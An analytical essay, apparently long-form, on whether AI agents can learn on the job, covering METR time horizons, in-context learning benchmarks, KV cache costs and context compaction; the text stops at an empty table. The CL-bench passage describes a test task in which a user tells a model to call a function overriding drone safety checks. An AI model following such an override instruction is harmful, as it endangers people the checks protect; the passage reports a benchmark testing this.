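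The plant started a second shift seven weeks after the first. Its workers had trained by watching the first shift for a week, yet almost from the start the second shift had fewer defects per car than the first. If the learning had been in the first-shift workers' knowledge and skills, the second shift should have begun with many defects and slowly improved. Levitt and colleagues also found that defects rose only slightly when more workers were absent. They conclude that most of the learning was in the plant's equipment and organisation.

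A fifth of the stations on the line accounted for more than 80% of the defects, and the same stations tended to have many defects on both shifts, which suggests the problem was the station rather than the worker. When an engineer moves a badly placed tool, every later worker benefits without learning anything. The closest equivalent for an agent is probably a test or script left in the project from an earlier session.

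This has limits. People still had to discover the problems, and the second shift benefited from seven weeks of other people's work. An assembly line also divides work into small, repeatable steps, so it should be about the easiest place to separate knowledge from the worker. The plant's learning didn't transfer well to new products. When it introduced a second and later a third version of the car, the new versions had much higher defect rates at first, and defects rose on the existing versions too.

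The Microsoft data hint at the same conclusion, though more weakly. Middle-level and senior hires took about 22% longer than entry-level hires to match their colleagues on files changed, with little difference on check-ins. Experienced developers should have more general skill, so they should have ramped up faster if that is what newcomers lack. However, Microsoft may have given them harder work, which would hide an advantage. New hires also said in the survey part of the study that knowing the languages and tools beforehand shortened their ramp-up.

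The same survey gives some reason for caution about simply writing everything down. Rastogi and colleagues received replies from 411 developers who had been at Microsoft for 6 to 13 months. Of the 405 who answered a question about missing project documentation, 267 said it delayed their first check-in. Others complained that documents were out of date or scattered. The developers thought talking to teammates and programming in pairs were the most effective ways to ramp up, and that colleagues who had recently ramped up themselves helped most. Much of what the new developers needed could probably have been written down, but nobody had done it.

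There is much less evidence about preferences, which none of these studies measures separately. New hires at Microsoft said that spending more time with their manager and team in the first month or two helped, but they could have been picking up context as well as preferences. So Patel's experience with his editors is still about the best evidence available on how much of a job consists of learning what someone likes.

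### One developer's first month

Imagine a developer with five years' experience who joins a team that maintains a company's billing system. This is an invented example, though several of the obstacles come from the Microsoft survey. Here are some of the things she learns:

| Week | What she learns | Kind | How she learns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which team grants access to the test data | Context | Asks around |
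| 1 | The program won't build without a setting that the instructions omit | Context | Fails, then searches old messages |
| 1 | The lead developer rejects changes longer than about 300 lines | Preference | Has one rejected |
| 2 | A nightly invoicing job blocks some updates until morning | Context | Breaks the job |
| 2 | How to write good queries in the company's in-house query language | Skill | Reads the manual, then writes about forty |
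| 3 | What the lead means by "simple" code | Preference | Goes through ten code reviews |
| 3 | How to track down faults that appear only under heavy load | Skill | Knew most of it, gets some practice |
| 4 | Which failing tests she can safely ignore | Context | Watches the results for three weeks |
| 4 | Why two earlier attempts to split up the payments code failed | Context | Has lunch with someone who was there |

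Five of the nine are context. Written down, they would fill perhaps a page, which an agent could read in seconds. The developer needed a month because most of the answers were in people's heads or in places she didn't know to look, and an agent would face the same problem unless someone, or an earlier session, had already found them. An agent can also find some answers more easily than she can. With a year of test logs, for example, it could calculate how often each of the failing tests fails for no good reason, which would be more reliable than the impressions she formed in three weeks.

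An agent may have less trouble with these two skills than one might expect. It already has general debugging ability from its training. The in-house query language is harder because it won't be in the training data, but a manual and forty worked examples would fit easily in the context window. It is unclear whether a model learns as much from reading examples as the developer did from writing them. A written procedure may also help.

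The lead's idea of "simple" is the hardest to write down. The 300-line limit fits in a sentence. If the lead could define "simple" as clearly, the developer wouldn't have needed ten reviews to work it out. An agent could save the ten reviews, with the rejected code next to the accepted code, and reread them before writing more. But it would have to work out the preference again in every session, and might reach a slightly different answer each time.

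If the project went on, the developer would learn less from colleagues in the second and third months and more from her own attempts. She might find, for instance, that moving the tax calculation first makes the invoices wrong in a way that only shows up at the end of the month. No colleague could have documented that before she started. An agent doing the same work would have to find it out for itself and then remember it.

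## Agent task lengths are measured against people new to the work

The developer on the billing team would need much longer for the same fix in her first week than in her second year. METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take newcomers, so a two-hour task is one that takes a newcomer two hours. This makes the time horizons an awkward guide to how agents compare with people who have already learned a job.

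### How METR times people

METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the paper that introduced the method. They work in the same software environment as the agents, generally with the same instructions and tools. METR records their screens to catch cheating and pays bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other contractors.

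A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of the n times. If three contractors finish in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two hours and twenty minutes. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicts agents' success better. METR estimated in January 2026 that ordinary averages would make its tasks look about 25% longer.

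METR estimates how long a task takes people using only their successful attempts. Leaving aside questions that take only seconds, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues ignored the failures because the pay scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to another task. But often fewer than half of the attempts at a long task succeed, so METR's lengths for those tasks may well be too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, finds that counting the failures raises agents' horizons by 28 to 47%. Ignoring failures therefore probably makes METR's estimates of agents' horizons too low.

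The newcomers' lack of context, by contrast, makes tasks look longer than they would be for an insider. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a software package's maintainer, who can guess the cause of a bug from past bugs and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough fix.

METR designed its tasks to need little of this learning, but it still takes people some time. In 50 recordings that METR staff watched, contractors spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they often spent 25 to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This may partly explain a result in Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, that among tasks taking people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are barely harder for AI.

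METR therefore suggests thinking of its two-hour tasks as work a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. It says an expert doing equivalent work in their usual job would probably need less time.

### Maintainers against outsiders

Kwa and colleagues ran a small experiment to measure how much longer newcomers take. They took five recent issues (requests to fix or add something) from one of METR's own code repositories, apparently the one that analyses its time-horizon data, and split one issue that contained two separate pieces of work. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took, and had outside contractors and three AI models attempt the same issues.

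Maintainers then scored the results as they would review a colleague's work. A score of 1 meant they could accept the change as it was, 0.75 meant they could accept it despite small complaints, 0.25 meant it needed minor changes first, and 0 meant it needed a fundamental rewrite.

| Issue | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Ratio | Extra minutes | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
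| 1 | 5 | 81 | 16 | 76 | 1 |
| 8 | 20 | 113 | about 5.5 | 93 | 0.25 |
| 9, first part | 235 | no attempt | | | |
| 9, second part | 5 | 69 (on a slight variant) | 14 | 64 | 1 |
| 10 | 20 | no attempt | | | |
| 11 | 5 | 93 | 18.6 | 88 | 0.75 |

This is the source of the often-repeated finding that newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, which is based on four comparisons. The low end comes from an attempt that the maintainers wouldn't have accepted without changes, so the true ratio for that issue is presumably higher. The only issue that took a maintainer more than 20 minutes would have been the most informative for long projects, but it has no recorded contractor time.

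The models' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. For example, issue 11 asked for simple comments in ten Python files. A maintainer did it in five minutes, and the models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) should usually have managed a task that short, but they failed in about thirty runs. A contractor took 93 minutes, and failure on a task of that length was unsurprising for those models. Kwa and colleagues concluded that time horizons may correspond better to the labour of people with little context than to that of people with a lot.

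But the ratio doesn't measure the value of context alone, because the contractors also lacked some skill. They were often slow because they didn't know the tools and techniques, and asked things like what bootstrapping was (a statistical method of resampling data). The models knew the tools but struggled with the larger context of a real codebase, so they mainly lacked context or the ability to use it.

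### What an eight-hour horizon means against a maintainer

If newcomers take k times as long as maintainers, the simplest way to convert an agent's time horizon from newcomer hours to maintainer hours is to divide it by k. An eight-hour horizon becomes 96 minutes at k = 5 and about 27 minutes at k = 18. By the same conversion, a project that takes a maintainer two weeks (80 hours) would take a newcomer 400 to 1,440 hours, or 10 to 36 working weeks.

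Horizons have been growing exponentially, so this correction is smaller in calendar time than it sounds. METR (2026) estimated in its Time Horizon 1.1 release that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, they grow by a factor of 5 in about 10 months and by a factor of 18 in about 18 months.

The ratio probably isn't constant, however. In the four comparisons it varies more than threefold, but the extra time is fairly steady, at between 64 and 93 minutes. That is what one would see if an outsider paid a fixed price to get oriented and then worked at roughly a maintainer's speed. Subtracting the average of 80 minutes gives a very different conversion:

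| Newcomer's time | Maintainer's time, dividing by 18 | Dividing by 5 | Subtracting 80 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 7 minutes | 24 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 8 hours | 27 minutes | 1 hour 36 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 40 hours | 2 hours 13 minutes | 8 hours | 38 hours 40 minutes |

Four data points are too few to settle which is right, but a little more evidence suggests that the ratio falls. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source projects, includes estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors attempted six of these without that preparation. Four were estimated at under 15 minutes, which METR converted to 3.9 minutes, and the contractors took 33 minutes on average, about eight times as long. The other two were estimated at one to four hours, which METR converted to 120 minutes,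 and the contractors averaged about 132. These comparisons cover only six tasks and rely on estimates rather than timed insiders.

A fixed ramp-up time of 80 minutes is surely too low for a large project, because a person needs to know more to redesign a billing system than to add a missing folder. The invented newcomer from earlier, who starts at 0.3 of full speed with a learning time of six weeks, is a better model. After four weeks she has done about two weeks' worth of an experienced person's work, a ratio of 2. After 12 weeks the ratio is 1.4, and after 26 weeks it is 1.2. Ramp-up never delays her by more than 4.2 weeks. With numbers like these, comparing agents with newcomers makes the agents look much better on short tasks but only modestly better on projects of several months.

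### Should an agent have to learn what the newcomer learns?

As the ratio shrinks, learning takes up more of the newcomer's time. In the example, it takes up half of a four-week baseline. An agent that completes such a task has either learned what it needed along the way or worked well enough without that learning.

Kwa and colleagues singled out a one-month horizon partly for this reason. They suggest that an agent with that horizon could acquire context as an employee does and then handle high-context work too, since new hires begin to finish onboarding after about a month. If so, the time horizon is a sort of test of Patel's argument, because the horizons of agents that can't learn on the job should stop growing somewhere short of a month.

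Task length only works as a test of on-the-job learning if the long tasks require learning, and METR's tasks are self-contained. A self-contained task could take a person a month because it involves a lot of coding, even if the instructions contain everything worth knowing. METR makes a related point about horizons of months or years. Most projects of that length involve collaboration, but the suite has no tasks in which the agent goes back and forth with a person. A three-year horizon could therefore mean doing a three-year project alone or with a manager's usual feedback, and neither interpretation is the right one.

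Samuel Albanie, a machine-learning researcher, took nearly the opposite view of the 5-to-18 result in a comment on the paper. He put the benefit of onboarding at roughly 10 times and argued that agents could get most of that too. Models take in text far faster than people, but nobody gives them what a new employee gets, such as chat threads with other developers, plans, emails and records of earlier work on the same server. He calls this unused information a "context overhang". Many valuable long tasks depend on context, so once companies supply it, he expects horizons to jump above METR's trend and then grow more smoothly.

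The argument is strong for the agents in METR's experiment, which received little more than an issue and a codebase, whereas the maintainers had been there for the discussions. A test of whether agents can replace maintainers should at least give the agents the documents the maintainers have.

Someone might reasonably doubt the rest of the argument. Much of what insiders know isn't in any document, as the complaints of Microsoft's new hires suggested. Part of the tenfold figure also comes from contractors not knowing the tools. The models didn't have this problem, so extra documents wouldn't close that part of the gap. Albanie notes that METR's employees are a selected group and might be faster for other reasons. The amount of text is also a problem. He imagines an agent that knows 10,000 emails and 100,000 chat threads. Even at 100 tokens per thread, the threads alone would fill a million-token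 context window ten times over, so the agent would need a way to find the right ones. He expects companies to eventually train models further during use, but later than this.

He also concedes a limit that more context wouldn't fix. On RE-Bench, the machine-learning research tasks in METR's suite, agents given a fixed amount of time got the best results by splitting it into several separate attempts and keeping the best one. A person who has spent four hours on a problem would rarely do better by forgetting that work and starting again. This limit is much closer to Patel's complaint than to a shortage of documents.

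Albanie set up a prediction market on METR's next doubling time, and it resolved "yes" after METR tested OpenAI's o3. He was right about the trend, but the result is little evidence for or against his explanation, because METR tested o3 on its usual low-context tasks.

A blogger's critique, *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, draws a simpler lesson from the same experiment. It argues that because most software work is high-context, a measure meant to show when AI will automate that work should use high-context tasks and compare agents with people who know the project. Such a comparison is hard to arrange because only a handful of people know a given codebase well, whereas METR can easily hire contractors for self-contained tasks.

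### Tests against people who know the project

In a randomised trial METR published in July 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on projects they already knew, with AI tools allowed on some tasks and not on others. The early-2025 models slowed them by 19%, according to the web summary *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. This was despite Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models of that period, having a time horizon of about an hour, which might have suggested it would help at least somewhat with tasks of that size.

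Missing context is a natural explanation for the slowdown. A maintainer who can fix something in five minutes loses time explaining the job to a tool that works like a newcomer and then checking the result. But the trial measured people working with AI rather than agents working alone, and people may also have been slow because they were still learning to use the tools. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes another test, in which an agent attempted a small set of the trial's tasks alone. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it, which fits the idea that insiders apply standards that the tests leave out.

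The 19% figure is a poor guide to current agents, which are far more capable. In January 2026 METR mentioned randomised trials among its plans for further measurements.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a more recent measure, METR's "expenditure horizon", which compares agents with insiders on cost. It is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Agents are cheaper below that budget, and people are cheaper above it. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two of the most active contributors and a separate estimate by an AI model both suggested that people need roughly 16 hours to speed up training by 1%, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR calls this estimate very uncertain.

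Six models, each with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The top of that range buys about 22 hours of an experienced contributor's time. Agents started from a version that people had already improved dozens of times, so the easy gains were gone. One contest also isn't much to generalise from, but METR has seen the same pattern in earlier tests, with agents ahead on small budgets and behind on large ones. A lack of on-the-job learning would produce this pattern, but so would other weaknesses, such as a shortage of original ideas. The contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and that kind of experience is easy to lose between sessions.

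In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that AI time horizons on real work are far shorter than those METR reports, and that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. He bases this on OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. He blames the messiness of real work in general. Missing context is part of that messiness, but his comparison doesn't show how much of the difference it explains.

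### How far the measure reaches

METR's suite has few tasks at the lengths most relevant here. Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 in the previous version. METR measured human times for only five of those 31, and the other 26 have estimated times. If the estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, the horizons of the strongest agents will be wrong in the same direction. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, though the doubling time changed by no more than 10% in every version of that analysis.

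METR's estimates were already very uncertain before agents outgrew its tasks. It put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR described its task suite as nearly saturated. In April, Lee (2026) wrote in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete, and in May METR added its warning about values above 16 hours. Witkin objects more broadly in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people METR timed are a small, biased sample.

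In November 2026 METR published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the new round includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker where the work needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Designing evaluations is closer to the high-context work the earlier suite avoided, since a useful evaluation depends on knowing what METR already has and what it needs.

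The lengths of the added tasks are also estimates. Timing people properly on multi-week work would be very expensive. Three attempts at each of ten two-week tasks would take 2,400 hours, nearly as many as the 2,529 hours of human attempts for the whole original suite, and many of the new attempts would probably fail.

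## Learning within the context window

METR's contractors spent part of each task getting familiar with it, and an agent has to do the same using only the text in its context window. The agent also reads its notes and summaries in that window, so a model that learns poorly from its context will benefit little from them.

### How a frozen model uses new text

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta released for anyone to download, has 80 of them. In each layer, the model uses its fixed weights to compute three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what information would help at this point in the text, the key encodes what kind of information the token offers, and the value holds the information itself. The layer compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, then adds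 up their values in proportion to how well they match. This operation is attention:

output = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₙvₙ

sᵢ = e^(q·kᵢ/√d) / (e^(q·k₁/√d) + … + e^(q·kₙ/√d))

Here q is the newest token's query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, and d is the length of the query and key lists. The score q·kᵢ/√d is high when the query and key match, and the shares sᵢ add up to 1.

Suppose an agent is about to write the command that runs a project's tests, and three earlier tokens have scores of 4, 1 and 0. The first token, from the command the agent used yesterday, gets 94% of the attention. Then the user mentions that the team has switched to a different command, and a token from that message scores 6. The new token gets 87% of the attention and the old one drops to 12%, so the agent's next action changes even though its weights haven't. Each layer of a real model has many "heads" that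 make such comparisons in parallel, and later layers use the results of earlier ones, so the model can combine facts from different parts of the text.

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software computes them once and keeps them in the chip's memory, in a store called the KV cache. The model reads this cache for each new token, which takes mostly memory reads and little arithmetic, according to Solmaz's notes on one of Patel's interviews.

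Models can use examples in the context window just as they use facts. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, made this in-context learning widely known. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates it with a prompt that pairs "sea" with "la mer" and "window" with "la fenêtre", then leaves a blank after "cheese". The model already learned the French word in training, so the examples only show which task to do. Dario Amodei described a harder case to Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026). A model given a list of house sizes and prices continues the pattern by doing a rough linear regression on numbers it has never encountered.

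Nobody is sure what happens inside the model in such cases. Karpathy suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that its layers may be running something like gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in training.

### How this compares with human learning

Karpathy compares the KV cache to working memory, and knowledge from training to a person's hazy memory of something read a year ago. A model answers questions about a book roughly correctly from its weights, and much better with the relevant chapter in its context window. Patel quantified the difference for Llama 3's 70-billion-weight version. It trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its weights store about 0.07 bits per token, while its cache takes up 320 kilobytes per token, about 35 million times as much.

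The comparison is misleading as a measure of learning, though. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that most training tokens contain little information, or little that is new. The cache figure also overstates how much information each token adds. Llama 3 chooses each token from about 128,000 possibilities, so 17 bits are enough to identify one, and the model can recompute the whole cache from the text. Most of the 320 kilobytes therefore consists of results the model computed from the token and the earlier text, stored so that the chip doesn't have to compute them again.

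Karpathy thinks a person builds up something like a context window during the day, and that during sleep the brain distils some of it into longer-term memory. In his view, models lack this second stage. Amodei places in-context learning between human short-term and long-term learning, and describes it as like learning on the job, but a little weaker and shorter-lived. He also points out that a million words would take him days or weeks to read, so a model can take in a lot before its session ends.

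### What models gain from examples

The gains from the first few examples can be large. In experiments on mid-sized models, *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that three examples in the prompt helped as much as further training on 5,000. But every model tested improved only up to a point as examples were added, then got worse, with a sharp drop beyond about 900 examples.

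*AdapShot* (2026) reports the same pattern. An 8-billion-weight Llama model answered 76% of the questions in a science quiz correctly with 256 examples in its window and 73% with 512, and ran out of memory at 1,024. On another quiz, a smaller Llama model answered only 23% correctly even with 1,024 examples, probably because the questions needed facts it had never learned. *From Few to Many* (2025) found that a few well-chosen examples can match or beat the full set, so a small number of examples may provide much of the benefit of a large set.

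All but the last of these results come from models far smaller than those behind commercial agents, and the larger models may benefit from more examples. For on-the-job learning, small numbers of examples matter most anyway. The new developer on the billing team worked out what her lead meant by "simple" from ten code reviews, and ten is well within the range where examples help.

### Learning new rules from supplied text

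A project also involves facts and rules that were not in any model's training data. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, tests whether models can learn these from a document. Domain experts wrote 500 contexts with 1,899 tasks. They invented some of the material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, and took the rest from altered or obscure sources. Everything a model needs is in the supplied text, and without it, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. In *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), an unrelated benchmark, agents that kept their whole history in context beat dedicated memory systems.

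With the text, GPT-5.1 did best, solving 23.7% of the tasks, and the ten models averaged 17.2%. But a model solves a task only if it meets every yes-or-no criterion, and tasks have 16.6 criteria on average. A model that met each criterion independently 92% of the time would solve about a quarter of the tasks. Failures probably cluster in the harder tasks, so GPT-5.1's real rate per criterion is likely lower than 92%, but a score of 23.7% doesn't mean that it misunderstood three-quarters of what it read.

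In one task, a user asks for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous goods and tells the model to call a function that overrides the safety checks. The drone company's manual contains no such function, and Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use it. But its alternative plan left out the request for airspace clearance, which the manual says is mandatory, and didn't specify which drone to send or where. Among GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55% ignored something in the text and 62% misapplied something in it, and many did both.

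Models did worst where they had to work out a rule from data or from a simulated environment, solving about 11% of those tasks compared with roughly 17% of the others. This is a problem for long projects because, while an agent can learn a rule from a manual if somebody has already written it down, the billing developer has to infer much of what she learns in her second and third months from her own results.

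Better prompting doesn't seem to be an easy fix. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve existing methods on the same benchmark and found limited gains over giving the model the full text. It traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to something in the task or the context, mostly explicit statements, so the models had nearly all the information they needed but failed to use it. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

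The models Dou and colleagues tested all date from 2025, and today's would presumably score higher, although GPT-5.2 scored 5.6 points below GPT-5.1. The contexts averaged only 10,400 tokens, about 1% of a million-token window, so the models mostly failed long before their context windows were full.

### Would six months of work fit?

As Patel presented the optimists' case, an agent could skip weight updates if its context window held the six months of experience that a new employee supposedly needs. Someone who listens to speech at about 200 tokens a minute for eight hours a day takes in 96,000 tokens a day, or 12 million over 125 working days. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* gets a similar figure of 100,000 tokens a day by adding 30,000 tokens of reading to 60,000 of thinking and rounding up.

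These estimates cover only words. Epoch AI estimates that recording a screen at two frames a second would use 500 tokens a second, or 1.8 billion over the same 1,000 hours. Agents also generate a lot of text themselves. The founders of Engram, a start-up developing ways to train models on a company's own information, told Sequoia Capital that a person will soon be producing tens of millions of tokens a day. Patel has put the requirement for a month of work at 100 million tokens. The estimate of 12 million is therefore near the low end, although a six-week project needs only about a quarter of that, 2.9 million.

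xAI's Grok 4.20 has the largest context window, 2 million tokens, of the 428 models in LM Market Cap's live list *Large Context Window AI Models*. GPT-6 Astra (listed as GPT Astra) has 1.1 million. By the estimate for speech, a million-token window would just hold two weeks of work, and Grok's would just hold four.

The largest context windows have not grown much. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro already held 2 million tokens in 2024, and Epoch AI reports that Google had a 10-million-token version but chose not to release it because of the cost. The one product near the six-month mark is SubQ, from the start-up Subquadratic. *Subquadratic Launches SubQ, a 12M-Token AI Model for Long-Context Tasks* (Harvey, 2026) reported a 12-million-token window at launch. However, Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ* attributes that figure to a research model, and its outside test result for a production model is for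 a 1-million-token preview.

### The size of the cache

Storing the text itself is trivial, since 12 million tokens of English take up only about 50 MB. The KV cache is the problem. Its size per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

where the 2 is for the key and the value. For Llama 3.1 70B this gives 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2, which is 327,680 bytes or about 0.33 MB. Llama's real window is 128,000 tokens, but if developers could extend it, the cache would grow as follows:

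| Period | Tokens of speech | Cache |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.96 million | 0.3 TB |
| Six weeks | 2.9 million | 0.9 TB |
| Six months | 12 million | 3.9 TB |

An Nvidia B200, an expensive high-end chip for running models, has 192 GB of fast memory. One user's six-month cache would fill about 20 of these chips, before counting the model's own weights. With ordinary attention, the chips also have to read the whole cache for every token they produce. At 8 TB per second per chip, each read takes about 25 milliseconds, which limits that user to about 40 tokens a second.

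Architecture changes these numbers enormously. Llama 3.1 70B already shares its keys and values between groups of heads. It has 64 heads that look things up but only 8 sets of stored keys and values, which makes the cache an eighth of what it would otherwise be. Alderson, in *A brief history of KV cache compression developments*, describes a more extreme method from 2019 that stores a single set for all the heads. It worsened quality and long-range recall. Some designs instead reuse one cache in many layers. This table applies these options to a model of Llama's shape:

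| Design | Cache per token | Cache for 12 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 64 key-value heads | 2.6 MB | 31 TB |
| 8 key-value heads (as released) | 0.33 MB | 3.9 TB |
| 1 key-value head | 41 KB | 0.5 TB |
| 8 key-value heads, one cache for all 80 layers | 4 KB | 49 GB |

The last design would fit six months on a single chip, although it would probably lose some quality. Commercial models may already be close to it. In his interview with Patel, Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, estimated roughly 1.7 KB per token from the 50% higher price Google charges for Gemini 3.1 prompts above 200,000 tokens. He assumed that reading the cache starts to take longer than the arithmetic at that length, and guessed that about 100 billion weights are active at a time. His estimate is about one two-hundredth of Llama's figure, but it is for how much the chip reads for each new token, and a model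 may store more than that.

With sparse attention, a model reads only a selection of the earlier tokens it has stored. Pope thinks this is a big improvement but a limited one, because a model that skips too much gives worse answers. He says memory limits have kept context windows at around 100,000 to 200,000 tokens for a year or two, and he doesn't see a good way past them. Epoch AI, by contrast, reports that context lengths are growing 30-fold a year. Pope's range is already out of date, since LM Market Cap lists 196 models with windows of at least a million tokens, but the longest windows haven't grown, which fits his explanation better than Epoch AI's trend.

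### What happens as the window fills

A window's advertised size is only an upper limit on what the model can use. One common test, MRCR v2, puts several near-identical requests in a very long conversation and asks the model to reproduce its answer to one of them. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, from March 2026, reports a score of 78.3% for Opus 4.6 at a million tokens. Subquadratic's launch page lists scores of 74 for GPT-5.5, 32.2 for Opus 4.7 and 26.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Subquadratic was selling a rival product, and the companies may have run the test differently. If the scores are comparable, Opus 4.7 scored less than half as high as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, so developers can't rely on long-context recall improving with each release.

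Epoch AI notes that models managing a simulated vending-machine business in Vending-Bench sometimes behave erratically and lose large sums well before their context windows are full. It also notes that models can give too much weight to mistakes made earlier in a long conversation, so users find it easier to start a new one. In tests by Dou and colleagues, every model shown solved a smaller share of tasks as inputs got longer. Claude Opus 4.5 declined the most, by more than 20% between inputs under 15,000 tokens and those over 120,000. Some of this may be because the tasks with longer inputs were harder.

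Amodei explained this degradation by saying that a model may get worse if it runs on longer contexts than it trained on, a remark Patel later took as a hint. He added that training on long contexts may be harder, but he called long context an engineering problem and said there was nothing to prevent it from working.

One possible cause is the way attention is divided among tokens. A relevant token with a score of 6 gets 29% of the total when surrounded by a thousand irrelevant tokens with scores of 0, but only 0.04% when surrounded by a million. It would need a score of about 13 to keep its 29%. Training on short texts alone puts little pressure on a model to learn such sharp distinctions. This is only an illustration, since real models have many heads and layers that can compensate.

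If Amodei is right, the remedy is to train on longer texts, which takes much more computation. With ordinary attention, a text ten times as long requires a hundred times as many comparisons. Patel suggested that developers would also get fewer training examples for the same compute. Subquadratic's *SubQ 1.1 Small Model Card* claims that its sparse attention needs 64.5 times less attention computation at a million tokens, which made training at that length practical. The claim supports Amodei's view that the obstacle is engineering, but Subquadratic has a commercial interest in making it.

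The length of training texts can't be the whole explanation, however. It could account for failures at a million tokens, but the texts in Dou and colleagues' tests averaged only 10,400 tokens, and the best model still solved under a quarter of the tasks. Frontier developers surely train on texts of that length.

### Does the cache scale, and does it compress?

Patel objected to relying on the context window, arguing that an ever-growing cache can't scale and that people, unlike the cache, compress what they learn. In his June 2026 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compares a model's exact recall of its context to that of savants who can recite tables of random numbers years later, and he doesn't think people usually learn this way.

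At current prices, rereading six weeks of speech from the cache would cost roughly $2.90 per request if GPT-6 Astra's context window were large enough. LM Market Cap lists Astra at $10 per million input tokens, and Patel recalls that cached text costs about a tenth as much. At 300 requests a day, the total would be nearly $900, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a skilled person's work at the $150 an hour METR used. With six months of speech in the window, the daily cost would be $3,600.

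The best reply to both objections is that the context window doesn't have to hold everything. In his interview with Amodei, Patel suggested that coding is unusual because the codebase acts as an external memory, and he doubted that many other jobs have one. Amodei replied that, if so, a model that reads the codebase into its context gets what an employee might spend six months learning. Patel seems right about other jobs, so the lack of on-the-job learning matters least in coding, where agents are already strongest.

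A model can also compress its experience without changing its weights. Epoch AI suggests that a model could use its idle hours to reorganise recent experience into a denser form. *Cartridges* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, does something similar. It has a model generate questions and answers about a long text, then uses them to train a small KV cache while leaving the model's weights unchanged. The small cache matched the ordinary one in quality while using 38.6 times less memory, which would reduce the 3.9 TB to about 100 GB.

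Training a smaller cache to match a model's ordinary one weakens Patel's claim that learning has to go back to the weights. But each new body of text needs its own training run, so the agent can't use the text immediately, which is what makes in-context learning useful. The smaller cache also inherits the ordinary cache's faults. If a model ignores half of what matters in a 10,000-token manual, the smaller cache won't fix that. Most deployed agents rely instead on compaction, a much cruder form of compression.

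## Summaries and handoffs between sessions of long-running coding agents

A coding agent that fills its context window usually continues from a summary of its earlier work. The main alternative is a handoff, in which the agent starts a new session with an empty window and reads files saved from the previous one. An agent working for several weeks would go through many summaries or handoffs, so losing even a little information each time could add up.

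### Compaction step by step

Coding agents differ in the details, but most of them do something like this:

1. The harness counts the tokens in the context window and starts compaction at a threshold, typically 90 to 95% of the window.
2. It asks a model, usually the one doing the work, to summarise the conversation.
3. It removes the old messages and puts the summary in their place. Some harnesses keep the latest messages word for word.
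4. It reloads some material from disk, such as the project's standing instructions.
5. It tells the model to carry on with the task.

The threshold figure comes from *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), which tested several kinds of compaction. The paper's prompt for step 2 calls for a summary of what the agent has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing and what comes next, along with the user's lasting constraints and preferences and the reasons behind important technical decisions. A summary that followed this prompt properly would have kept the reason for the optimisation that Patel saw Claude Code undo.

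Claude Code and Codex handle these steps differently:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
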